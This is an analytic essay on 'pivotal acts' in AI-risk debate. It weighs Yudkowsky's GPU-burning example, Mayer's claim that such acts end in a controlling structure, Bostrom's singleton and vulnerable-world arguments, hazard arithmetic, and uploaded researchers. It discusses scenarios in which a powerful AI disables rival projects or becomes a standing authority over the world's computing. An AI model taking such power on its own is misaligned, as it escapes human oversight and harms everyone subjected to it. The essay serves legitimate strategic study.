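# Pivotal acts that do not seize control, and whether they still need a controlling structure later

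## What a pivotal act is, and what counts as control

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that settles humanity's situation for the better, or makes that far more likely. The danger comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI would pursue aims that its makers did not intend and that are ruinous for humanity. Alignment research looks for ways to build an AGI without such aims. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build a misaligned AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act either ends that period or makes a good end to it much more likely.

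Some proposed pivotal acts look like takeovers, which is what many people think of when they first see the phrase. In these, one group builds a powerful AI before anyone else and uses it to disable all the others. Other proposals put nobody in charge, at least at first. They include running scanned human minds as software to do research very quickly, making people more intelligent, spreading an understanding of the danger, and founding an institution. It is an open question whether these proposals avoid a concentration of control or only postpone it.

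### Why anyone looks for one

The best-known case for needing a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI ruin* (2022), he argues roughly that weaker and weaker actors will become able to build AGI, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading developer has the capability to destroy the world, he wrote, five others will have it too. If all the strong actors held back together, they would only delay the point at which weaker actors could destroy the world, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

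On this view, one careless project is enough to cause disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that every project able to build AGI carries an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe. The probability that all of them avoid catastrophe is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, with five projects, and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, with fifty. A developer that makes its own system safe removes only its own share of the risk, so to reduce the danger further it has to change what the other forty-nine projects can do.

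Yudkowsky thought a weak AI, one too limited to be dangerous, could not do this. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarked, but it does not keep the next laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If people could stop every other AGI project by their own efforts, they would not have to wait for AI. He held that they cannot, because the other projects do not want to stop and are about as capable as the people who would stop them. People would therefore have to use a system that can do things they could not work out how to do themselves. He argued that such a system is too capable to be safe through weakness, and is safe only if its builders have succeeded in aligning it.

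His usual example of a large enough task was burning all the GPUs in the world. He offered it as a mild overestimate of the power required, without advocating it, and chose it because he expected every real candidate to be outside what people can respectably discuss. Destroying the GPUs once would not be enough, since manufacturers would make more. Whatever destroyed them would have to keep destroying new ones until the world had reached some better arrangement, and would have to withstand the owners' objections in the meantime.

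The weakest premise in this argument is that other people will be unwilling to stop. *AGI ruin* treats that unwillingness as close to fixed, but specialists disagree. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team assessed Yudkowsky's points individually. Among the points that divided them most were his claims that cooperation is impossible and that no weak pivotal acts exist. One respondent thought that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy time. Another suggested that narrow AI could help people to cooperate. A third answer, on weak acts, was that the solution might need no highly capable general agent, and possibly no AI. These are brief opinions from eight people at one company, not worked-out plans. Still, in its summary the group accepted that somebody has to end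 the acute risk period, while rejecting the assumption that a few people must do so in one unilateral act. The claim that someone must end the danger therefore requires much weaker assumptions than the claim that doing so takes an overwhelmingly powerful AI, and proposals that seize no control rely on the first claim without the second.

### The definition, and why it is strict

The term is older than *AGI ruin*. Yudkowsky published his definition in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" at first covered disasters too, so an AI wiping out humanity would have been a pivotal event. But researchers had no clear term for winning moves alone, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for good events, those that "decisively settle a win,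 or drastically increase the probability of a win", and "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones.

The narrower meaning appeared just as the term was becoming more widely used. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, recalled hearing people discuss it only from 2020 on, and much more after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought most people had picked up the term from context without reading the definition. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the forum where much of this debate takes place, lists the exchange between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo on the difficulty of alignment under 15 November 2021.

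The definition is deliberately strict. Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch. When somebody's favourite project turns out to matter less than they had hoped, they may argue that it might still be relevant through some long chain of causes. One of Arbital's examples is a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment. Its author, applying for an AI safety grant, could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each link may hold, but the paper still doesn't change humanity's position.

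Another example is an AI confined so tightly that it can only establish whether theorems chosen in advance are provable, with a machine checking each proof and then discarding it. This would help mathematics, which helps alignment research, but so do many other things. According to Arbital, many strained arguments that an act is pivotal rely on its contribution to some general good that many other things already contribute to. Uploading researchers does count as pivotal, because the world would otherwise have no uploads.

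To show where the line falls, Arbital describes a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AI systems far beyond human ability, with red aces standing for good ones and black aces for ruinous ones. The rest of the deck holds lesser AI systems, which may be useful or profitable but do not affect which aces lie further down. The dealing goes on until an ace of either colour appears, or some other card that stops it. Now consider what a new card could do:

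| Effect of the card | Arbital's verdict |
|---|---|
| Permanently prevents any ace from appearing | Astronomically significant, though not necessarily good |
| Raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% | Pivotal |
| Raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% | Highly desirable, but not pivotal |
| Makes the dealing 1% slower | Not astronomically significant |

An act that seizes no control can count as pivotal by improving the odds of a good outcome, even while the danger continues. If those odds rise to 90 percent, for example, a 10 percent chance of a bad outcome remains. Calling a proposal pivotal therefore doesn't specify what happens between the act and the end of the danger.

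People most often stretch the term "pivotal act" when they apply it to delay. Raemon complained of hearing it used for anything that would hold AGI back by a few years or decades. A commenter on the same page explained that a six-year delay is enough if there is a second plan that will bring lasting success provided humanity survives six years past the arrival of AGI. Without such a plan, the commenter said, somebody must be able to extend the delay for as long as the work takes. Another commenter wanted to drop the term because it divides a continuous range of actions artificially and nudges people towards heroics. The reply was that people who dislike the frame should leave it alone and not dilute it, because many vaguely helpful plans, even combined, never get the world out of the acute risk period. That seems right, whether it takes one act or many to end that period.

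### What counts as control

"Control" is as hard to define as "pivotal". The most useful reference point is a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

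Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would fit this description. So would a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagined one that merely enforced a few background conditions and remained almost undetectable in daily life. A singleton need not be a government. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those cultures and their values would together be an "agency" in his broad sense. Or a moral code that required its followers to favour one another might spread. Once it had enough followers, and they could monitor compliance well enough, outsiders would do better by joining, and the code could become universal. Bostrom added that the code would have to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, so a widespread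 opinion would not be enough.

A singleton also need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous number of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants could decide its aims. Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, including dangerous arms races. But if a singleton goes bad, it, unlike a state, has no neighbours that can overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants.

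Keeping the world free of misaligned AGI takes less than a full singleton, because it requires stopping everyone from building such a system but not the power to set taxes or redraw borders. The looser term "controlling structure" here means anything that reliably keeps everyone from building a misaligned AGI, whether an agency, a treaty system, an AI or, on the widest reading, a shared conviction. Of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to survive challenges is harder to do without, because an inspectorate that any large state could abolish when it became inconvenient would not be reliable.

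Large-scale political power does not guarantee protection either. Arbital lists a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. It doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that such a government could hold off the danger only while its monitoring worked, and would be no closer to knowing how to build an AGI safely.

### Mayer's claim

In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, posted on LessWrong on 5 November 2023, Johannes C. Mayer argued against the habit of equating pivotal acts with taking over the world. He pointed out that the definition concerns results, so eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would be a pivotal act if it stopped anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI.

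Mayer still held that preventing misaligned AGI takes a great deal of control over the world, because it means constraining the state of the world so that no misaligned AGI can arise. People alarmed by this often say they hope for regulation instead. Mayer answered that effective regulation would itself require an entity with a great deal of control.

Mayer separated the act from its outcome. Some acts directly create a position of power. Others, called indirect here, only start a process that leads to one, and the person who starts it may have very little power at the time. Mayer counted an indirect act as pivotal as long as the process was very likely to end in a position of power. But he wrote that every pivotal act he knew of "will still ultimately need to result in the creation of some powerful controlling structure". In the discussion below the essay, he added that until he wrote it,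 he had assumed a pivotal act must directly put some entity into a position of great power.

"Any I know of" is a generalisation from the cases that had occurred to one author, so a single good counterexample would defeat it. He also uses "controlling structure" very broadly. He imagined an article so clear and infectious that every reader would understand alignment too well to build a misaligned AGI by accident, and he held that the controlling structure would still exist in that world, distributed across the readers' brains. A sceptic may suspect that a claim this broad cannot be falsified, so anyone testing it first has to establish whether any case could count against it.

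An indirect act tends to sound harmless because its first step is harmless. Anyone judging such a proposal can use four questions to examine the rest of it.

1. Whom does the act itself make powerful? The answer "nobody" needs checking. Mayer's own example of an indirect act is a person who uploads himself and runs a million times faster than before, and he noted that such a person could probably gain enough control to deal with all existential risks directly.

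2. What must happen next? Between the act and the end of the acute risk period lie steps that particular people or machines have to take, and each can fail. A delay with no second plan attached fails here.

3. What then holds the danger down? The proposal should name the controlling structure and explain how it binds the least careful actor, since the average actor's good sense does not protect anyone from the exception.

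4. Who could misuse that, and who could end it? If too many people can end the structure, it will not last as long as the danger does. If nobody can, a bad one may be permanent: Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might be stable for ever.

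## The argument that control must come in the end

Mayer reported only that the pivotal acts he knew of all end in a controlling structure, and offered no proof that every one must. A longer chain of reasoning lies behind his claim, and most of its links come from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The ability to build AGI spreads to more and more actors, and nobody can take it back.
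2. Sooner or later one of them will use it carelessly or with ill intent.
3. A single failure is enough for catastrophe.
4. Prevention therefore has to cover every capable actor, and has to last as long as the ability does.
5. Whatever prevents everyone from doing something for that long is in control.

The claims that dangerous AI will spread, that someone will misuse it, and that a single failure would be fatal are empirical, and any of them could be wrong. The argument concludes from them that prevention must be universal and lasting, but this follows less strictly than it seems to. The further step from prevention to control depends on what "control" means.

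### How fast the ability spreads

Nobody has measured how fast the ability to build AGI spreads. The nearest substitute is how fast the abilities of the best current systems become available to everyone else. The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, so customers can use them only through those companies' services. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model.

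Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of overall capability, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the closed developers' lead has grown slightly, if at all.

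The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that the private ones may overstate it, because testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade them. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the top open model in cyber capabilities was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. All these figures are well under the two years that Yudkowsky allowed between the leading developer and the next five, though they concern today's models and he was writing about AGI.

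Catching up may also take much less computation than getting there first. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0 in Epoch's data, and Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2. The difference is well inside the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. If both estimates are roughly right, Moonshot came close to OpenAI's result within six months with about a tenth of the computation.

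These numbers show finished models spreading, but the ability to train them is harder to spread. In Epoch's data, only a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, make the strongest open models. The lag would grow if those companies stopped publishing weights or their governments forbade it. So the evidence supports rapid spread as the default, but it doesn't establish that nobody could slow it.

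Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that an ability cannot be taken back once it has been invented: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. But he also says that a vulnerability can close, either because protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the harm or because civilisation regresses too far to use the invention. Prevention therefore has to last only as long as the danger, even if the knowledge lasts much longer.

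### Malice, carelessness and honest error

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He reasons that any person has some small chance of being willing to commit mass destruction, whether from hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity, so if enough people have the means, some will do it. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, objects that few people want a global catastrophe. This objection is fair for technologies that require a large organisation, since a would-be destroyer would need other people's help.

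But the argument about AGI doesn't require anyone to be malicious. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. A developer in that position can dread the outcome and launch anyway. The argument doesn't require rivalry either. Suppose many well-meaning groups each judge for themselves whether some step is safe, and any of them can take it alone. The most optimistic group then decides for all of them. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse, and notes that the chance of somebody acting approaches certainty as the number of independent actors grows.

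Experts can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of lithium's two main isotopes would contribute to the reaction, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nuclear physics was a more mature science then than anything alignment researchers can use to check a system today.

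Some future technologies could put mass destruction in individual hands. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of dangerous people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut this risk by only about 5 to 10 percent. Nobody knows within several powers of ten how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology not yet invented. If the number is equally likely to lie anywhere across three powers of ten, halving the residual would prevent the devastation in about a tenth of cases. If the range is six powers of ten, it would do so in about a twentieth.

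### Whether one failure is enough

Civilisation can absorb many more failures with some technologies than with others. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It would still take hundreds of separate attackers to cause devastation, which he defines as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or a halving of world output for over a decade. In another, a semi-skilled team of five makes a pathogen in a year, and a single release kills billions.

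In the control argument, misaligned AGI belongs to the same class as the pathogen. The usual reason given is that a sufficiently capable system would foresee and defeat attempts to stop it. That is plausible for a system far more capable than any other, but much less plausible for one that appears among many rivals of similar ability, some of them working for people who want to contain it.

The yearly hazard is roughly N × p × q, where N is the number of actors able to build AGI, p is the chance per year that any one of them produces a misaligned AGI, and q is the chance that nobody contains it. Saying that one failure is enough amounts to setting q to 1. A treaty that closes projects lowers N, better alignment methods lower p, and defence lowers q.

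### What survival requires

Let h₁ be the hazard in year one, h₂ the hazard in year two, and so on. To survive T years, humanity has to survive each of them, so the yearly survival chances multiply. For small hazards, the chance of getting through a year, 1 − h, is very close to e⁻ʰ, and multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents. The chance of surviving the whole period is therefore

S = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)).

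Only the total hazard matters, not whether it comes in a single year or is spread over a century. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real hazard.

| Illustrative assumption | Sum of hazards | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty actors at 1% a year each, for ten years | 2 | a little over 13% |
| The same twenty actors, for a century | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| Twenty actors at 0.005% a year each, for a century | 0.1 | about 90% |
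| Total hazard of 0.2, halving every year, for ever | 0.4 | about 67% |
| Total hazard of 0.2, falling by a tenth every year, for ever | 2 | a little over 13% |
| Total hazard of 0.2 in year one, 0.2/2 in year two, 0.2/3 in year three and so on, for a century | about 1.04 | about 35%, and still falling |

The argument for control is strongest when the yearly risk stays constant. Twenty actors who each seem fairly careful, with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing catastrophe, would leave humanity a little over a 13 percent chance of getting through a decade. For a 90 percent chance of getting through a century, each actor would have to be about 190 times safer, with a yearly chance of roughly one in 19,000. Reducing the risk by a fixed factor, even a large one, only delays the likely catastrophe. If containment worked nine times out of ten, the total yearly hazard would drop from 0.2 to 0.02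 and the chance of surviving ten years would rise to about 82 percent, but the chance of surviving a century would be only a little over 13 percent.

A structure with gaps also gives us more time. If it reliably stopped nineteen of the twenty, the chance of survival would be about 90 percent over ten years and 37 percent over a hundred. The claim that prevention must cover everyone is therefore close to true over a century but overstated over a decade.

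In the halving case, by contrast, survival never falls below about 67 percent, even though the hazard never reaches zero and nobody ever stops every actor. Humanity needs the hazard to fall fast enough for its sum over time to stay small, and permanent control is only one way to achieve that. In the last row of the table, the hazard shrinks every year but too slowly, so its sum grows without limit and the probability of survival approaches zero.

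This becomes harder as more actors gain the ability. If each actor halves its own risk every year while the number of actors grows by half, the total risk falls by only a quarter a year, and the chance of long-run survival is about 45 percent instead of 67 percent. If the number of actors doubles every year, the total risk does not fall.

Two assumptions in the steady cases favour the pessimist. The first is that the twenty actors fail independently, though in practice they may copy one another's methods. If all of them used the same technique and it could fail only everywhere at once, with a 1 percent chance a year, the chance of surviving ten years would be about 90 percent. The second is that the hazard is known. If there is instead an even chance that alignment turns out to be easy and the hazard negligible, and otherwise the hazard stays at 0.2 for ever, the chance of survival never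 falls below 50 percent. Catastrophe is near certain only if the hazard stays high on every plausible view of the problem.

In these terms, an exchange in the comments under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* is about how fast the hazard will fall. One commenter compared AI to a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from layered defences and intervention at many points, and little from one heroic act. He expected developers to pursue alignment partly out of self-interest, because aligned systems perform better. He thought such pressures could become strong enough without any event that looked decisive at the time, but did not claim that self-interest alone would be enough. His opponent replied that no smooth process leads from the world of 2022 to a good future without major deliberate action, and that we can learn little about something as new as AGI from general lessons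 about complex systems. Neither estimated the rate. The nuclear analogy also gives little attention to the plant's operator and regulator.

### Why melting the GPUs once is not enough

People discussing pivotal acts often cite a short version of Yudkowsky's GPU example, in which an AI melts all the GPUs in the world and then shuts down. This is attractive because the AI has one narrow task, which might make it easier to build safely than an AI with open-ended aims, and because it does not remain to rule anyone afterwards.

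But manufacturers would make more GPUs. Suppose the destruction brings the hazard to zero for five years, after which it returns to 0.2 and stays there. Fifteen years after the act, the chance of survival is a little over 13 percent, the same as it would have been after ten years without the act. The act moves the survival curve five years to the right without changing its shape.

In Yudkowsky's own version, machines keep destroying GPUs, which gives engineers a strong reason to design chips that the machines would not recognise as GPUs. To keep up, the machines would have to judge for themselves which hardware is dangerous, and the act would then have become a standing authority over the world's computing.

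The alternative is to pair the delay with a second plan that uses it. One commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* said his usual candidate was to delay AGI by ten years and solve the alignment problem in that time. He expected the problem to be a lot easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve within the six-month lead he thought OpenAI had at the time. Another commenter distrusted fixed deadlines because he thought that a plan that relies on doing something very novel within a set number of years makes the kind of assumption that often turns out to be false.

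In the illustration, five quiet years followed by a hazard that halves every year leave long-run survival at about 67 percent. That figure depends on the halving, and the delay matters only if it made the halving possible. Publishing even a complete solution to alignment would not by itself lower the hazard. The least careful developers would have to use it, and they will do so voluntarily only if the safe method is about as cheap and effective as the unsafe one. If it costs much more, someone has to force them to use it, and the second plan needs its own enforcer.

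### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The most fully developed published argument related to the control argument is in the rest of Bostrom's 2019 paper, which is about technology in general and mentions AI only in passing. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors, and they cannot reliably solve coordination problems among themselves when vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, with many actors pursuing their own interest and a few bent on destruction.

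Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world stable: restricting technology, changing people's motives, expanding preventive policing, and strengthening global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention because it would amount to permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is worth doing, but it cannot solve the problem if destruction permanently has the advantage. Changing motives can help when only a few actors have the dangerous capability, but it does little when millions have it. He thinks the remaining two options, policing and governance, would together stabilise most vulnerabilities.

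The kind of control AGI would call for depends on who can build it. While only a few companies and states can, the danger resembles an arms race, and Bostrom's general remedy for arms races is an institution able to bind states. He also thinks a more peaceful outlook in even a few powerful states could help greatly. Closer surveillance of private citizens does little against an arms race, and he suspects it could worsen relations between states. If small groups became able to build AGI, agreement between states would no longer be enough. Every state would also need a way to police its own population, and Bostrom's example is an extreme form of surveillance. The shorter the lag between closed and open models, the shorter the period in which agreement between states could work without such policing.

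Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He describes the reason the hypothesis provides for surveillance and global governance as "roughly proportional" to the probability that it is true. He sets the drawbacks of both almost entirely aside and gives no overall verdict. Citing the paper as proof that the world needs a controlling structure therefore overstates his claim.

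Bostrom is firmer about the need to prepare early. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, and eliminating all or most of the weapons could have reduced the risk and saved over ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom infers that the world should not count on improvising cooperation once a danger is obvious. This history counts against optimism about voluntary restraint, and equally against the inference that a controlling structure will come because one is necessary.

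The published objections address different parts of the hypothesis. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether one must assume that technological development continues. That assumption is open to question for AGI, because people could in principle decline to build it. But the refusal would have to hold in every country for as long as necessary, so a controlling structure would still be needed to maintain it.

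In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković questions waiting for dangerous inventions to appear before policing them. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. Early warning would help against surprises, but AGI is already a known possibility, and people disagree about how dangerous it is and who should refrain from building it. Ćirković writes only that measures could suppress the key threats "one way or another" after the mapping, without specifying how, which is the question at issue in the argument about control.

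Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that totalitarianism drives a significant part of it to extremes. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but if the effect is real, an oppressive controlling structure would reduce the number of people able to build a dangerous system while giving more of them a reason to.

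There is also a dispute over what Bostrom said. According to a reply to another critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a narrow class of cases, such as a pathogen with which one malicious user could kill billions. The reply is right that he never recommends it for all cases. But his summary for policymakers makes the broader claim that a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in individual hands would require real-time worldwide surveillance.

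### Competition without a catastrophe

A separate argument by Bostrom reaches a stronger conclusion from a different danger. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which competition among advanced minds slowly removes everything worth having, even though nobody builds a misaligned AGI and no sudden disaster occurs.

He sketches two ways this could happen. In the first, human minds running as software outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because those who do so outcompete those who don't. Eventually the economy is rich and complex, but nobody conscious is left to benefit from it. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but those who spend no time on play, friendship or art outcompete the rest, and life becomes drudgery. The process could be quick, because software minds could copy themselves almost instantly and their population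 could double in days or less.

Bostrom sees two possible remedies. The first is to prevent such competitors from arising, which he thinks is hopeless because some people alive today would gladly make the trade, and new variants would keep emerging unless society stopped changing. The second is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising minds that keep the qualities we value. A single country can do this at home, but it then grows more slowly than rivals that do not. If, for illustration, two equally wealthy powers grew at 2 and 3 percent a year, the slower one would have about 27 percent of their combined wealth after a century and less than 1 percent after five centuries. Selection would therefore continue, but among states instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because it would have no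 outside competitors.

The argument depends on the assumption that competition leads to a terrible outcome by default. Bostrom writes that there is no strong reason for or against assuming this. He also warns that creating a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

The argument doesn't support Mayer's claim as it stands, because that claim is about misaligned AGI. People could prevent every misaligned AGI and still drift into either of Bostrom's scenarios. The remedy also wouldn't suit Mayer's purpose, because steering evolution takes powers over taxation and reproduction that an AI inspectorate doesn't need, and the task has no natural end.

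### Three readings of "controlling structure"

The strength of Mayer's claim depends on whether the phrase means any reliable constraint, a body that enforces a rule, or a singleton.

If a "controlling structure" is any reliable constraint, as it was for Mayer when he counted the understanding in a population's heads as one, then the claim is close to true by definition. If misaligned AGI reliably fails to appear, there must be a reason, and on this reading that reason is the structure. A few cases could still count against the claim. AGI might turn out to be much harder to misalign than people fear, so that the world was kept safe by a fact about the technology rather than by any arrangement of society. Or people might go on building misaligned systems that others always contained, so that the danger ended although nobody had prevented the building. And the halving hazard describes a world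 that has a good chance of surviving without ever being reliably safe. These exceptions keep the claim from being empty, but a reader can still learn very little from it about what a given proposal would have to set up.

The claim that control must come in the end is substantial if "control" means an enforcing body, which could be an agency, a treaty organisation or an AI that finds violators and stops them. For the claim to be true, the premises about spread, misuse and single failure must all hold, and good alignment methods, defence and shared restraint must be unable to reduce the hazard fast enough without enforcement. Nobody has established whether that is so.

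Bostrom's historical examples suggest that enforcement short of world government can achieve a good deal. Under the Montreal Protocol, states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and he gives part of the credit to treaties and nonproliferation efforts. But the ozone layer can tolerate a few violators, and a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, a regime that lets nine states acquire the technology is inadequate.

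The strongest reading is that the world must end up with a singleton, and it needs much more support than the other two. One would have to show that a body governing only AI could not withstand the states it is meant to restrain unless it also held supreme power over everything else. The vulnerable world argument doesn't show this. In it, Bostrom says the governance he has in mind need not be able to make states cooperate on many other issues. He adds that, for the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose a solution in a sufficiently dire emergency would in theory be enough. His evolutionary argument does imply that a singleton is needed, but only if unchecked competition is as destructive as he fears it might be.

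Mayer's examples fit the broad reading best, while the worry about takeovers applies to the singleton. The two are easy to confuse because the same two-word term covers both. Someone can agree that misaligned AGI must be reliably impossible without agreeing to an inspectorate, let alone one that no state could overrule.

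## Uploading human researchers

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a human mind reproduced in software from a detailed scan of the brain. Nobody has made one. The idea appeals to people who would rather not trust an AI with the hard thinking, because humans would still do it, only much faster.

### Two proposals and the time they gain

Arbital's version starts with an AI that can build molecular nanotechnology but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI works out how to do this without simulating a whole human brain as a test. The operators then upload about fifty researchers, who work on alignment at 10,000 times normal speed.

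Mayer's version has one person and no such AI. This person knows how to upload himself, runs a million times faster than before, can copy himself, and can read and rewrite any part of his own brain. Mayer doesn't say where the knowledge comes from.

| Time that passes outside | For an upload at 10,000 times | For an upload at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | about a week | nearly 2 years |
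| One hour | about 14 months | 114 years |
| One day | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| One week | about 190 years | about 19,000 years |

In a single day, fifty researchers at the lower speed would put in nearly 1,400 years of work between them. But the table counts only thinking time. A researcher who needs to train an AI system and watch what it does has to wait for the training run, and a run that takes a week on ordinary computers would feel like 190 years. Let f be the share of a project's normal duration that consists of such waiting, and s the speed-up of everything else. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

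1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If waiting makes up 1 percent of the work, researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed finish 99 times faster, and researchers running at a million times normal speed finish 100 times faster. If waiting makes up 10 percent, both finish about ten times faster. Mayer's extra factor of a hundred therefore adds almost nothing unless the problem can be solved by thought alone or the uploads can run their experiments on hardware as fast as their own.

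Arbital concedes that the uploads might fail to solve alignment, so creating them would not by itself save the world. It counts the act as pivotal because the fifty researchers would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. They would have almost unlimited time to check their work, which would immediately change the best strategy for everyone on their side. The gain is in serial research, where each step depends on the one before. One day of the uploads' work provides as many hours of research as 1,400 ordinary researchers do in a year, but it also lets each upload pursue a line of thought that would take an ordinary researcher 27 years. Arbital claims that decades or centuries of such work could make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly everything of value and one that achieves nearly nothing. That is a judgement about how alignment research works, and nobody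 has measured how much an extra century would help.

Mayer thought his single upload would very likely end the danger. The upload could either take control of the world himself or solve alignment and build an aligned AGI. Mayer noted that some entity ends up with a great deal of control in both cases.

He leaves out a third possibility, in which the upload solves alignment and publishes the solution. No person or machine would then hold the control that Mayer describes, but developers would adopt the method voluntarily only if it were about as cheap and effective as the unsafe ones. A fast upload could spend subjective centuries looking for such a method, which improves the odds of finding one, but nobody knows whether one exists.

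### Whether uploads would build a controlling structure unasked

Neither proposal requires the uploads to govern anyone, but they might end up doing so because people who run as software could organise themselves in ways that living people can't. Shulman (2010) describes these ways in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads who will each accept deletion to further the group's aims.

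Such a group could raise its output by saving its members' states regularly and noting when each was at its best. For each short task, it could start a copy from one of those moments and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best copies as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest.

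The same technique would produce staff that the group can trust. The group picks one upload, tests its psychology exhaustively, puts it in staged situations and inspects its software. Every copy begins with the loyalties of the original. Experience would normally change those loyalties, so each copy works only briefly before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces it. The group can have as many members as its hardware allows, all with the same values.

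Some people would probably consent to this. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who holds the first view may regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a cause. Few volunteers are needed, because copies of one person can make up the whole workforce.

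Competition would then favour the groups whose members consent. If copying is cheap, wages fall until they barely cover the rent on the hardware, and a lineage of uploads with even a modest productivity advantage can outbid the others for the resources they need to exist. A country that forbade the practice would fall behind, as in Bostrom's evolutionary argument, but far sooner. Shulman mentions economies that double every few weeks. Even if a rival's economy doubled only once a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

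He also gives a military example in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Inhabitants who care about their own survival have strong reason not to strike, because each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism would lose 90 percent of its copies, but it already deletes and replaces its copies every day, and it could rebuild with the spoils. Growing back from a tenth takes a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if each doubling takes three weeks. The threat of retaliation, on which nuclear deterrence relies, would therefore no longer deter such a power.

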